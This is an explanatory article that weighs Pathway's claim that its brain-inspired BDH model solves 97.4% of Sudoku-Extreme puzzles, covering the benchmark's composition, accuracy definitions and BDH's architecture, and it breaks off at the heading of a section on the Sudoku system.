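# Pathway's BDH model and its 97.4% score on Extreme Sudoku: how to judge the claim

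## What Pathway claimed, and the terms needed to follow it

BDH, short for (Baby) Dragon Hatchling, is a neural network architecture, a general design from which engineers can build many AI models. It comes from Pathway, a startup in Palo Alto, California, which took some of the design's principles from the brain. In a post of 17 March, Pathway (2026) reported that a BDH model solves 97.4% of roughly 250,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, and that leading language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, score 0% on the same task. The puzzles belong to Sudoku-Extreme, a public set that another company, Sapient Intelligence, released in 2025. The BDH model is not public. Pathway's researchers have since called it their "Sudoku system", and "BDH Sudoku system" is a useful name for it because "BDH" alone means the whole family of models built on the architecture.

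Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, returned to the subject on 26 May in a TechRadar opinion piece, *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* (2026). She argues from the 0%, which she reads as a structural limit of language models, and doesn't mention the 97.4%. The news reports of July 2026 are based on an interview she gave to WION, an Indian news channel. In it, she qualified the claim, saying that BDH's advantages in scaling (whether the design holds up as models grow) and cost still have to be proved through benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare systems.

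Pathway says it has about 27 people and names NATO, Formula 1 and the French postal service La Poste as customers. Its established product is a framework that developers use to process live data, while BDH is open only to a waitlist and to design partners, according to the investor-research site Sacra. Pathway cited the Sudoku result when it announced new funding at a valuation of $500 million in August 2026, so it also has a commercial interest in the figure.

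### The terms

A Sudoku is a grid of 9 × 9 cells, some already filled. The solver fills the rest so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box holds each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. If a row lacks only a 4, the empty cell takes the 4. Hard puzzles have few cells this easy to fill, so a person may have to guess a digit, follow the consequences until they break a rule, and then backtrack, which means undoing the guess.

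Sudoku is a constraint satisfaction problem, which KU Leuven's *Sudoku Assistant* defines as a problem that consists only of constraints, with nothing to optimise. Another example is drawing up an exam timetable in which no student sits two papers at once, where any timetable that follows the rule is acceptable. Pathway chose Sudoku because anyone can check a finished grid, while producing one requires searching through possibilities that affect each other.

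A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The straight line *y = ax + b* has two, *a* and *b*. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a small network with 27 million parameters on Sudoku-Extreme, and Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* cites a model from Meta with 405 billion. Training means adjusting the parameters until the network's outputs match known answers on a set of examples called the training set. Researchers then measure the network on a separate test set, because a network tested on examples it has already seen could score well without having learned the subject, like a pupil who saw the exam paper in advance.

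Language models take in and produce text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or single characters. For example, "unsolved" might be split into "un" and "solved". Given "The capital of France is", the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, adds a likely one such as "Paris" to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

Most language models are transformers. In a transformer, each position in the input receives information from the others through attention, which calculates how much each of the others matters to that position. Live Science gives the example of the word "bark", which can relate to a dog or a tree depending on the words nearby.

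Pathway conflates the two terms. Its March post captions a picture of a hard puzzle "this is what transformer-based models cannot solve". "Language model" describes what a network is for, while "transformer" describes how it works inside. The 27-million-parameter network, Sapient Intelligence's Hierarchical Reasoning Model, consists of two interacting transformer modules and writes no text. It receives a Sudoku as a row of 81 symbols, with a special symbol for blanks. Pathway's own researchers credit it with strong Sudoku results in *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a different BDH model. The caption is therefore too broad. At most, the 0% is evidence against transformers that work through language.

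A language model can work on a problem by writing out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. For 17 × 6, it might write that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42 before giving 102. Each of these tokens takes computation, because the model has to turn its internal state into a token and read it back in before continuing. Stamirowska objects to more than the added computation. She told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that reasoning should not be only linguistic and that developers have in effect glued chain of thought onto a design that handles time and experience badly.

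Pathway favours the alternative, latent reasoning, in which the network changes its internal numbers many times and converts only the final state into an answer. In a Sudoku, the internal numbers for one cell might represent both 3 and 7 as likely for several rounds, then only 7 once the neighbouring cells rule out 3. Engdahl and colleagues say more generally that such a state can hold partial hypotheses without spelling out each one.

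Latent reasoning usually needs a recurrent network, which repeatedly applies the same layers to its own previous state. An old method for finding the square root of 2 works in a similar way. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly replaces it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*, so 1 becomes 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. The guess is the state, and it improves while the rule stays the same. For BDH-CQ, Engdahl and colleagues write the step as *H*ᵣ₊₁ = *F*(*H*ᵣ, *S*), where *H* is the network's working state, *S* is its memory of the examples it has received, and *F* is the fixed calculation.

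### The results table, entry by entry

Pathway's March post contains one small table of results, with a note on sources beneath it. Put side by side, the entries are these ("LLMs" are large language models):

| | BDH | "Leading LLMs" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme | 97.4% | 0% |
| Relative cost | "10x lower", no chain of thought | "High", with chain of thought |
| Source of the accuracy figure | Pathway's internal data | Sapient Intelligence's 2025 paper |

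On 250,000 puzzles, 97.4% would leave about 6,500 unsolved. The post does not define "accuracy", and the definition makes a large difference. Exact accuracy is the share of puzzles with every cell right, while cell accuracy is the share of individual cells that are right. KU Leuven's page gives the example of a program that recognises the digits of a Sudoku one cell at a time. If it is right 99% of the time, it gets all 81 cells right in only 44% of grids. By the same arithmetic, 97.4% cell accuracy would mean about 12% of grids were fully right, if errors were independent. Pathway almost certainly means exact accuracy, since it wrote in August that BDH "solved 97.4%" of the puzzles, and its home page, *The Post-Transformer era starts here*, has "solve rate" next to the number.

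Pathway took the 0% score for language models from *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Wang, Li, Sun and colleagues, the paper in which Sapient Intelligence presented its own Sudoku-solving network. The score covers OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which is labelled "8K", probably meaning a cap of about 8,000 tokens on its written reasoning. All three came out in early 2025, so they were over a year old when Pathway called them leading. Pathway states the figure inconsistently, as "close to 0" in its headline and 0% in its table, while Stamirowska wrote "exactly 0%" in TechRadar. The table combines measurements by two organisations, and Pathway reports no run of its own in which BDH and a language model were tested on the same puzzles under the same conditions.

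The cost entry is the weakest. Pathway gives no price, hardware or time per puzzle, and it does not say whether "10x" refers to one of the three language models or to an average of them. The source note cites Sapient Intelligence's paper only for the accuracy score, so the cost ratio has no outside source. The ratio's meaning is also unclear because the language models solved no puzzles. BDH may well be ten times cheaper per attempt, but the language models have no cost per solved puzzle to compare with BDH's. By contrast, Pathway gives cost figures for BDH-CQ that a reader can check. Engdahl and colleagues report about 0.85 seconds per task on an Nvidia H200 chip at $3 an hour, which comes to $0.0007 per task.

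"Top-1 accuracy", a phrase from the note under the table, means that only the model's first answer counts. This is stricter than allowing a second answer. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, BDH-CQ solves 24.25% of tasks with its first answer and 29.5% when allowed two. If Pathway applied the rule as stated, the 97.4% doesn't include any puzzles solved on a second try.

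According to the same note, BDH used neither chain of thought nor "solution backtracking". Excluding backtracking matters because ordinary Sudoku programs guess and then undo guesses that lead to contradictions, and a network with such a program attached could score well while contributing little. Later in the post, though, Pathway lists the ability to "backtrack when needed" among the skills that Sudoku requires. The two statements are consistent if the note refers to an explicit search outside the network and the later passage refers to revision inside it. Engdahl and colleagues' brief description of the Sudoku system, which "iteratively refines a visual state until it satisfies the puzzle constraints", fits that reading, but Pathway has not explicitly confirmed it. In August, Pathway added that BDH used "no external tools", which would also exclude having a model write and run a Sudoku-solving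 program.

The post omits details that a research paper would normally include: the Sudoku system's parameter count, a description of its training set, and how Pathway kept training puzzles separate from test puzzles.

### How the claim travelled

The Sudoku result was part of a longer campaign. One of Pathway's founders is quoted in XYZ's *Pathway wants to rewrite the economics of AI* as saying that seed funding in 2024 and a move to the United States began a new phase, which the company kept secret for about a year. Pathway launched BDH on 1 October 2025. When it announced on 1 December that BDH ran on Amazon's and Nvidia's infrastructure, it still called itself a "data company".

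Coverage after the March post repeated the 97.4% figure without adding evidence, and some of it introduced mistakes. Computer Weekly's *Pathway builds truly native reasoning model to solve LLM Sudoku stumbling blocks* mostly repeats the post. On 27 March the podcaster Krohn (2026), in *A Post-Transformer Architecture Crushes Sudoku (Transformers Solve ~0%)*, wrongly presented Sudoku-Extreme as Pathway's own new benchmark. Krohn called the gap between 0% and 97.4% categorical, but cautioned that BDH was still early and that Pathway had shown the architecture only at about a billion parameters. Sacra credits the 97.4% to the 150-million-parameter BDH-CQ. Engdahl and colleagues do not support that, because they reserve the name BDH-CQ for the model in their paper and mention the Sudoku system separately, as earlier work. Neither a billion nor 150 million parameters is a safe figure for the size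 of the system that solved the puzzles.

The BDH-CQ results, which Pathway publicised on 11 August, are relevant to the limit Stamirowska set in July. They include a measured cost, but for a different model on a different test, so they don't support the "10x lower" figure in the March table. Engdahl and colleagues state that early experiments from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters show the same scaling pattern as transformers, but they don't give the measurements. They do report that evaluators from the Polish group Bielik AI and from New York University reproduced the ARC-AGI-1 score without access to the model's weights (its parameters). The evaluators are also co-authors of the paper, so the check is less independent than the word "audit" suggests, but it is still more than Pathway has offered for Sudoku. In its March post and August funding announcement, the company doesn't name any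 outsider who has tested the 97.4% score.

### What a judge has to settle

Judging the claim involves four questions. The first is what Sudoku-Extreme tests and how hard it is to score 97.4% on it. The second is whether Pathway ran a network trained on a great many similar puzzles or a general-purpose model with no such training. Those are different achievements, and the answer also determines whether the comparison with language models is fair. The third is what caused the score, which even a fair comparison would leave open. It could be the brain-inspired design, or it could be training and repeated computation, which other small networks can also have. The fourth is how much, if anything, a Sudoku result shows about treatment plans, legal work and supply chains, where Pathway expects the same ability to help.

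## What Sudoku-Extreme contains and what a score on it means

### Singles, guesses and backtracking

Sudoku players call the easiest steps in a puzzle "singles". In the 4 × 4 version below, every row, column and 2 × 2 box must hold the digits 1 to 4, and dots mark blank cells.

```
1 . | . .
. . | 2 .
----+----
. 3 | . .
. . | . 4
```

Only 3 fits in the top right cell, because the row already has a 1, the column a 4 and the box a 2. This is called a naked single. Both 2 and 4 fit in the cell to the right of the 1, but the top left box needs a 2 and the second row already has one, so the 2 has to go in that cell. This is called a hidden single. Williams (2026) explains in *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* that the cell determines the digit in a naked single, while the digit determines the cell in a hidden single. Singles are enough to fill the rest of this grid.

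The next puzzle comes from Sudoku-Extreme. It has 26 clues (the digits filled in at the start) and no singles of either kind.

```
5 . . | . 2 7 | . . 9
. . 4 | 1 . . | . . .
. 1 . | . 5 . | 3 . .
------+-------+------
. 9 2 | . 6 . | 8 . .
. 5 . | . . . | . . 6
6 . . | 7 . . | 2 9 .
------+-------+------
8 . . | . 7 . | . . 2
. . . | . . . | . 8 .
. . 9 | . . 3 | 6 . .
```

Expert players know more advanced patterns that might help, but a solver that uses only singles has to guess. A good place to guess is the seventh cell of the top row, where only 1 and 4 fit. If the solver tries 4, the row's 1 has to go in the cell to the right. After that the singles run out again, and the solver has to make a second guess that depends on the first.

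The puzzle's only solution has a 1 in the seventh cell, so the first guess was wrong, but it hasn't caused a conflict yet. The conflict appears only after at least one more guess, when some cell has no possible digit left or some digit has no possible place. The solver then has to backtrack past the later guesses to the first one. Such puzzles are hard because a wrong digit can go undetected for a long time.

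### What is in the set

Sapient Intelligence built Sudoku-Extreme because it considered the usual research collections too easy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe how they compiled it from existing sources:

| Sources | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| Easy: a set from the data-sharing site Kaggle, a list of 17-clue puzzles, and random samples of Sudokus | 1,149,158 |
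| Hard: lists that Sudoku enthusiasts keep of exceptionally difficult puzzles | 3,104,157 |

The 17-clue puzzles are among the easy ones, even though 17 is the fewest clues that can give a Sudoku a single solution. A puzzle with few clues isn't necessarily hard. With so few, each clue has to rule out possibilities that the others leave open, which usually produces many easy steps. In *Nerd Sniped*, an essay on writing Sudoku solvers, the programmer Dillon reports that singles alone solve 45% of the 17-clue puzzles and that only 0.07% have no single at the start.

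About 27% of the puzzles therefore come from easy sources. The rest are much harder than newspaper puzzles, and Wang and colleagues chose them because the Sudoku community considers them exceptionally difficult for people. This makes some of the publicity misleading. Pathway introduces a hard Sudoku as something many people treat as "a morning warm-up", and Krohn told listeners that any reasonably practised person could do the task with a pencil, which may be true only of the easy quarter.

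The company then divided the collection, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. Wang and colleagues made sure that no test puzzle is a relabelled or rearranged version of a training puzzle. A random division would not have ensured this, because two Sudokus can look different and still be the same puzzle. If every 1 becomes a 2 and every 2 becomes a 1, the solution changes in the same way and the reasoning stays identical. Swapping two rows within the same band of boxes also preserves the puzzle. Relabelling the digits, rearranging rows and columns, and reflecting the grid can together produce up to about 1.2 trillion versions of one puzzle (9! × 6⁸ × 2).

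The full training set has 3,831,994 puzzles. For its main experiments, the company used a smaller training set of 1,000 to see how much a network could learn from few examples. The test set has 422,786 puzzles, according to Deng, Sun and colleagues (2025), who tested their own network on it in *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement*. The full training set and the test set add up to 1,465 more puzzles than the easy and hard sources. One of the hard sources is a list called Magictour 1465, so the published total for the hard sources probably leaves it out.

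### How hard the puzzles are

Each puzzle has a difficulty rating, which is the number of times tdoku, a fast solver program, has to backtrack before finding the solution. Wang and colleagues also call these backtracks "guesses", although a correct guess needs no backtrack. The average rating for Sudoku-Extreme is 22, and the 26-clue example above has a rating of 18. Wang and colleagues give an average of 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a set of handmade puzzles from Sakana AI (2025).

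The comparison is a valid measure of how much a program has to search, but it doesn't show that Sudoku-Bench is easy. Sakana AI chose handmade puzzles because each contains an idea that lets the solver avoid brute-force search. Such a puzzle could take a person hours even if tdoku solves it with almost no guessing. Many puzzles in Sudoku-Bench also have extra rules that tdoku can't handle, so the 0.45 figure presumably covers only those with ordinary rules.

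A rating also depends on the solver, so the average of 22 reflects tdoku as well as these puzzles. Dillon's simplest program makes about 22 million guesses per 17-clue puzzle, while three of the best programs average between one and two on the same puzzles. Williams compared several computer methods for solving Sudokus and concluded that measured effort depends on the method and on what is counted, as well as on the puzzle.

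The puzzles' difficulty also varies widely around the average. *SudokuDiT-Extreme-1k*, the web page of a very small network trained on 1,000 of the puzzles, reports that on its first attempt the network solved 75.2% of test puzzles rated 2 or less, 3.9% of those rated 10 or more, and 22.7% overall. Together with the network's scores for repeated attempts, these figures imply that about a quarter of the test puzzles are rated 2 or less, which agrees with the share that come from easy sources.

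The easy puzzles alone can't account for a score of 97.4%, though. On a test set with this mix, a model that solved every puzzle in the easy quarter would still have to solve about 96.5% of the others to reach that score. The mix matters much more for low scores, because a network that gets 20% may be solving little except easy puzzles.

Among the hard puzzles, tdoku's rating is a poor guide to which ones a network will fail. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) examined a recurrent network on 1,000 test puzzles from one of the hard lists. The puzzles it never solved had lower ratings than those it solved within its normal number of steps. The correlation between a puzzle's rating and whether the network ever solved it was only 0.095 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This is one network on one source, but it suggests that these puzzles are hard for networks for different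 reasons than they are for tdoku. The puzzles Pathway's model still fails may therefore not be the ones with the highest ratings.

### The unexplained 250,000

Pathway says that Sudoku-Extreme "contains about 250,000 extremely difficult instances", but the public test set has 422,786 puzzles, not all of them difficult. Neither the March post nor the coverage of it explains the difference. A smaller release from Sapient (listed as Sapient AI) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has only about 21,100 puzzles.

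Pathway's figure is not the only one that differs from the public release. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) describes Sudoku-Extreme as a collection of about 50,000 puzzles with 17 to 25 clues. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) trains on the first million puzzles and tests on only 1,000, and *C-voting* (2026) also tests on 1,000. Researchers evidently use the name for quite different selections. There are several ways in which Pathway could have arrived at its number:

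- It may have tested on a random sample of the public test set. In that case the 97.4% should hold for the whole set.
- It may have kept only the harder puzzles, as its wording suggests. Leaving out the easy sources would reduce the test set to roughly 310,000, so reaching 250,000 would take a somewhat stricter cutoff. The score would then be more impressive than the same score on the full set.
- It may have made its own division of the 4.25 million puzzles. The result would then depend on whether Pathway also kept equivalent puzzles apart.
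- It may have used another collection, in whole or in part. The hard puzzle pictured in the post comes from a website called Extreme Sudoku. But the post takes the language models' 0% from Sapient Intelligence's paper, and in this case the two scores in its table would be for different puzzles.
- The number may simply be wrong, for example because someone took it from an older version of the data.

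Pathway has published nothing that settles which of these is right. A list of the puzzles it used, or even a count by source and rating, would be enough.

### What 97.4% means

Wang and colleagues score networks by exact accuracy. *C-voting* calls this measure "board accuracy", and *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* calls it "sequence accuracy" and also reports cell accuracy.

Pathway probably means exact accuracy too, but it is still useful to work out how far apart the two measures can be. The earlier estimate, that 97.4% cell accuracy would solve about 12% of grids, allowed for errors in all 81 cells. The clues are already in the puzzle, so a sensible model makes mistakes only in the blanks. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) puts these at about 56 per puzzle. If a model gets each blank right 97.4% of the time, and mistakes in different cells are independent, the share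 of grids it gets entirely right is

0.974⁵⁶ ≈ 0.23, or 23%.

The same calculation in reverse shows how demanding exact accuracy is. For 97.4% of grids to be entirely right, the accuracy in each blank must be

0.974^(1/56) ≈ 0.9995, or 99.95%.

That is about one mistake in every 2,100 blanks.

In practice the mistakes are not independent. If a model puts a 4 where a 1 belongs, the 4 is missing from its proper place in that row, and other cells are likely to go wrong as a result. For example, the network in *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) had a cell accuracy of 96.93% when its developers ran it on all 422,786 test puzzles. If its mistakes were independent, fewer than 20% of the grids would have been fully right, but its exact accuracy was 95.11%. In the grids that failed, about 63% of the cells were wrong on average.

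If Pathway's figure turned out to be cell accuracy, the share of puzzles solved could still be anywhere from far below 97.4% to just under it. The 23% applies only if mistakes are scattered at random. Pathway could remove the uncertainty by publishing both cell accuracy and the share of puzzles solved.

Chance is a much smaller concern. The usual formula for the sampling error of a percentage, with *p* as the score and *n* as the number of puzzles, gives

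√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.974 × 0.026/250,000) ≈ 0.0003,

which is about 0.03 percentage points. If Pathway drew another 250,000 puzzles of the same kind, the score would almost certainly stay between 97.3% and 97.5%. With 1,000 puzzles the sampling error would be about 0.5 points, which is still small compared with the gap between 97.4% and 0%. However, the formula accounts only for luck in drawing the puzzles. A test set that is easier than people assume, or that overlaps with the training set, produces a misleading score however many puzzles it contains.

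### What ordinary programs can do

Conventional programs solve all of these puzzles very quickly. The basic method is guessing and backtracking, as in the 26-clue example. Because the program eventually tries every possibility it hasn't ruled out, it is bound to find the solution.

Its speed depends mostly on how it guesses. Dillon's simplest program works through the blank cells in a fixed order and needs an average of 1.37 million guesses per puzzle on the Magictour list. When Dillon changed it to always guess in a cell with the fewest possible digits, the average fell to 647 guesses and the program ran about 25 times faster. A guess in a cell with only two possible digits has an even chance of being right, and a cell with none immediately exposes an earlier mistake.

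The fastest programs guess even less because they work out more of the consequences of each guess before making another. Dillon timed three of them on one of Sudoku-Extreme's source lists, which contains over two million hard puzzles. They solved about 14,000 to 18,000 puzzles a second. At 14,000 a second, 250,000 puzzles would take about 18 seconds and the whole public test set about 30. Computer scientist Peter Norvig's *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle Quickly* describes a program of about five pages that solves 40,000 hard puzzles a second, although on different puzzles.

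A network that gets 97.4% of Sudokus right is a worse solver than software that has existed for years. Researchers run the test on a network to find out what it can learn. In a conventional program, a programmer has written the rules of Sudoku and a search method. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained received only puzzles and their solutions, and had to learn how to get from one to the other.

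## How BDH works and how it is applied to Sudoku

Pathway has described BDH in detail as a language model but has published very little about the version that solves Sudoku. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) presents the architecture in two forms. In the graph version, neurons exchange signals over individual connections, roughly as they do in a brain. The GPU version rearranges the calculation to suit graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models. All the paper's experimental results come from the GPU version, but the graph version is easier to understand.

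### Neurons that signal to their neighbours

Each neuron in BDH has an activity level, a number that is never negative. It sends signals only to the neurons it is connected to, and each connection has a strength that multiplies the signal. Excitatory connections make the receiving neuron more active, and inhibitory connections make it less active. If the inhibition outweighs the excitation, the receiving neuron gets no new activity.

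Training sets the strengths of BDH's permanent connections, which then stay fixed while people use the model. BDH also has temporary connections that serve as its memory of the current text. Their strengths start at zero and change as the model processes the text.

The temporary connections follow a principle called Hebbian learning, after Donald Hebb, who proposed it in 1949. When activity in one neuron leads to activity in another, the connection between them gets stronger. Suppose a story includes the sentence "Anna is a vet." A neuron that responds to "Anna" and one that responds to "vet" become active in quick succession, which strengthens their connection. A later mention of Anna can then partly reactivate "vet". Kosowski and colleagues compare such a connection to a logical rule, "if *i*, then *j*". Its strength determines how readily *j* becomes active when *i* is active, but doesn't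 indicate whether the rule is true.

BDH passes each token through several layers, usually eight. In each layer, three equations update the neurons and the temporary connections:

```
x  = x' + ReLU(Gx y')
y  = ReLU(Gy σ x) ⊙ x
σ⁺ = (σ + Gs ⊙ (y' xᵀ)) U
```

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* and *y* are lists of *n* activity levels, one for each neuron. *x* builds up from layer to layer, while *y* is new in each layer. *x*' and *y*' are their values in the previous layer.
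- *Gx* and *Gy* are *n* × *n* tables of permanent connections, in which excitatory strengths count as positive and inhibitory strengths as negative.
- σ is the *n* × *n* table of temporary connections that earlier tokens have left in this layer. σ⁺ is the updated table, which the next token will use.
- *Gs* determines which pairs of neurons can form a temporary connection.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
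- ⊙ multiplies two lists or tables entry by entry.
- *y*'*x*ᵀ is a table of products. Its entry for neurons *i* and *j* is *y*'ᵢ × *x*ⱼ, which is above zero only if both neurons are active.
- *U* makes older memories fade. In the simplest case, it multiplies every strength by a number slightly below 1.

### One update by hand

This example has four neurons, and any pair can form a temporary connection, so *Gs* has no effect. In the previous layer, *y*' = (1, 0, 0, 0) and *x*' = (0, 0, 0, 1). In *Gx*, neuron 1 has permanent connections to neuron 2 (strength 2) and neuron 3 (strength −1). In *Gy*, neuron 4 has connections of strength 3 to neurons 2 and 3. An earlier token has left one temporary connection of strength 0.5 between neurons 4 and 2.

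The first equation sends neuron 1's activity through *Gx*, which gives (0, 2, −1, 0). ReLU turns the −1 into 0. Adding *x*' gives *x* = (0, 2, 0, 1), so neuron 2 has become active and neuron 3 has not.

The second equation reads from memory. Neuron 2 has an activity of 2 and its temporary connection to neuron 4 has a strength of 0.5, so the memory sends a signal of 0.5 × 2 = 1 to neuron 4. The permanent connections in *Gy* turn this into (0, 3, 3, 0). Multiplying by *x* entry by entry gives *y* = (0, 6, 0, 0). A neuron needs support from both the current input and memory to be active in *y*. Neuron 3 received as strong a signal as neuron 2, but it is inactive in *y* because its activity in *x* is zero.

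The third equation strengthens connections. Neuron 1 was active in *y*', and neurons 2 and 4 are active in *x*, so the connection between 1 and 2 grows by 1 × 2 = 2 and the one between 1 and 4 grows by 1 × 1 = 1. If *U* multiplies every strength by 0.9, the new strengths are 1.8 and 0.9, and the old connection fades from 0.5 to 0.45. The network has learned an association without changing any permanent connection, so if neuron 2 is active again at the next token, the memory will send a signal to neuron 1 as well as to neuron 4.

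### The version for graphics processors

Full tables of connections soon become too large. For a model with 25 million parameters, Kosowski and colleagues use 32,768 neurons, and a full *Gx* for that many neurons would have more than a billion entries. The GPU version replaces the tables with low-rank matrices, which are pairs of long, thin tables that approximate a large square one when multiplied together:

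```
v  = LN(E y')
x  = x' + ReLU(Dx v)
y  = ReLU(Dy LN(ρ x)) ⊙ x
ρ⁺ = (ρ + v xᵀ) U
```

Here *E* compresses the activity of all *n* neurons into a message *v* of *d* numbers, with *d* = 256 in the paper's models. *Dx* and *Dy* expand a *d*-number message back into *n* signals, one for each neuron. LN (layer normalisation) rescales a list so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and the models generally fail to train without it. The memory ρ, which has *d* × *n* entries, is a compressed form of σ, and ρ⁺ is its updated value. The other symbols mean the same as before.

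Apart from the normalisation, this is the graph version with *Dx* times *E* in place of *Gx*, *Dy* times *E* in place of *Gy*, and a temporary connection possible between every pair of neurons. *E*, *Dx* and *Dy* contain almost all the parameters, about 25 million (3 × 32,768 × 256).

Each neuron now contributes to a shared message that all the neurons receive, rather than signalling only to its neighbours. Kosowski and colleagues compare this change to replacing wires with radio.

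The lists *x* and *y* are much longer than the corresponding lists in a transformer of the same size, which has 480 numbers per token in the paper's smallest comparison. Their entries are never negative, and most entries in *y* are zero. A list that is mostly zeros is called sparse, and it lets a model represent a combination of concepts by switching on a few neurons out of many.

BDH's attention works differently too. A transformer keeps two lists of numbers for every token it has read, a key and a value. For each new token, it calculates how well every earlier key matches it and combines the values accordingly. The store of keys and values, called the cache, grows with the text.

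BDH uses linear attention, in which the match between two tokens is simply the product of their *x* lists, without the further step that transformers apply to the scores. This makes it possible to add up the past in advance. Leaving out the fading, and writing *s* for an earlier token,

Σ *v*ₛ (*x*ₛᵀ*x*) = (Σ *v*ₛ*x*ₛᵀ) *x*.

The left side compares the current token with every earlier one. The right side gives the same result from a single running total, ρ, so the model can discard the individual tokens.

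The running total, ρ, has a fixed size. In the 25-million-parameter model, it has about 8.4 million entries per layer, or 67 million across eight layers. The matching transformer stores 8,640 numbers per token, so its cache becomes larger than BDH's memory only after about 7,800 tokens. A Sudoku has 81 cells, so avoiding a growing cache would bring little benefit by itself.

Adding memories together also creates noise, because a token that partly matches many earlier ones recalls a mixture of them. Kosowski and colleagues prove that linear attention can keep between √*n* and *n* facts distinct in each layer, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Reaching *n* requires the facts to be only weakly related. They also found that, in practice, old memories overwhelm the model unless they fade.

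BDH's sharing of parameters between layers is also relevant to Sudoku. All its layers use the same *E*, *Dx* and *Dy*, so the model applies one fixed calculation to its own output eight times for each token. BDH is therefore recurrent from layer to layer as well as from token to token. Kosowski and colleagues acknowledge that some transformers also share parameters between layers.

### What the experiments found

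The main experiment compared BDH with transformers modelled on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at six sizes from 25 million to 800 million parameters. All the models trained on European Parliament proceedings in English, Polish and Czech, in which each sentence came with its translation. They learned to predict the next byte of text (roughly one letter), and translating was part of the same task. Each model processed about 1.2 billion bytes, or around three passes through 380 megabytes of text.

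Both designs improved with size. The version of BDH that matched the transformers at every size was an extended one called BDH-GPU', which adds gates to control how much information passes through and combines predictions from all layers. Kosowski and colleagues say in the paper's summary that BDH rivals GPT-2, but they say only that the plain version described above generally compares favourably.

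The comparison was careful in some ways. Kosowski and colleagues trained the models on the same data and tuned one training setting for the transformers separately at each size. However, 380 megabytes is very little text for a model with 800 million parameters, and they themselves recommend BDH when data is scarce. GPT-2 was also six years old by then. The experiment is reasonable evidence that BDH works as a small language model, but it didn't test reasoning.

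The paper reports that about 5% of neurons are active, measured in *y*. The training did not explicitly push the models towards this level. In a separate test, a model with 65,536 neurons read a random eight-letter word eight times in a row, after a fixed opening sequence. In its second layer, between 4% and 7.5% of the neurons were active while it memorised the word, compared with about 2.5% during the repetitions, when it could predict what came next.

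Kosowski and colleagues also looked for temporary connections that respond to a single concept. In a translation model with 49,152 neurons, they found one that strengthened when the name of a currency appeared and another that strengthened when the name of a country appeared. The currency connection responded both to "British Pound" and to the French "livre sterling". To test it, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency. The connection was stronger for the currency sentence in about 95% of the 2,500 possible pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence.

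That is good evidence for this one connection. But the researchers found it by searching for connections that distinguish sentences with the concept from sentences without it. With so many connections to search, a few successes don't show that most have a clear meaning. The GPU version also doesn't store individual connections, so the researchers had to reconstruct σ from the neurons' activity.

In another experiment, the researchers joined two models, one trained to translate between English and French and the other between English and Portuguese, by putting their neurons side by side without further training. The combined model translated both languages into English nearly as well as the originals, with prediction errors of 0.40 and 0.39 compared with 0.36 and 0.34. When translating from English, it mixed up French, Portuguese and Spanish, and its errors more than doubled.

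Krohn uses the 5% figure and the Hebbian memory to explain why BDH does well at Sudoku. Both come from the paper on language models. Pathway hasn't published any measurement of neuron activity or temporary connections in the BDH Sudoku system.

### How far it resembles a brain

Several features of BDH have counterparts in the brain. Its activity is sparse and never negative, it has excitation and inhibition, and it keeps short-term memories in the connections between neurons. Some of its structure also developed during training. Kosowski and colleagues examined the strongest permanent connections among 8,192 neurons of one model and found clusters, along with a few neurons that had far more connections than the rest. They consider this structure typical of natural networks that process information.

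The resemblance is weaker in the models that Pathway trained. Their neurons communicate through a shared message instead of individual connections, the whole network updates in fixed rounds, and layer normalisation uses an average over a whole list of numbers. Kosowski and colleagues chose their update rule partly because they knew how to train it on graphics processors, which made experiments 100 to 100,000 times more efficient than with rules they could train only on ordinary processors. The largest model in the main comparison has about a million neurons, compared with about 80 billion in a human brain.

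The biggest difference is in how BDH learns. Its permanent connections come from backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, which measures the error in the output, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed, and adjusts them all slightly. How this relates to learning in the brain is unknown. In BDH, backpropagation also works backwards through earlier tokens. When Kosowski and colleagues removed that part, the models could still produce some language but could no longer match concepts between languages. Their prediction error for English rose to between 0.75 and 1.05. A normally trained model has an error of about 0.65 even when it ignores the sentence it should be translating.

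BDH therefore uses Hebbian learning only to remember the current text. Kosowski and colleagues compare this to a person's memory over minutes, and say they have no direct answer to how a brain turns such memories into lasting knowledge. Pathway nevertheless claims in its March post that BDH "learns from every interaction" and can reach an advanced-beginner level in a new game in as little as 20 minutes. The 2025 paper contains no mechanism for such lasting learning, and the post describes no experiment that shows it.

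Pathway has become more cautious about comparing BDH to the brain. The 2025 paper calls BDH biologically plausible and suggests that it explains one way human neurons could produce speech. Its evidence is that an artificial network built on these principles can process language, but this doesn't show that brains use them. The paper includes no measurements of real brains and proposes them as a next step. By August 2026, Engdahl and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the earlier paper, were calling the design "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". The later description is better because BDH borrows some principles from biology but does not reproduce how a brain works or learns.

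### What is known about the Sudoku system

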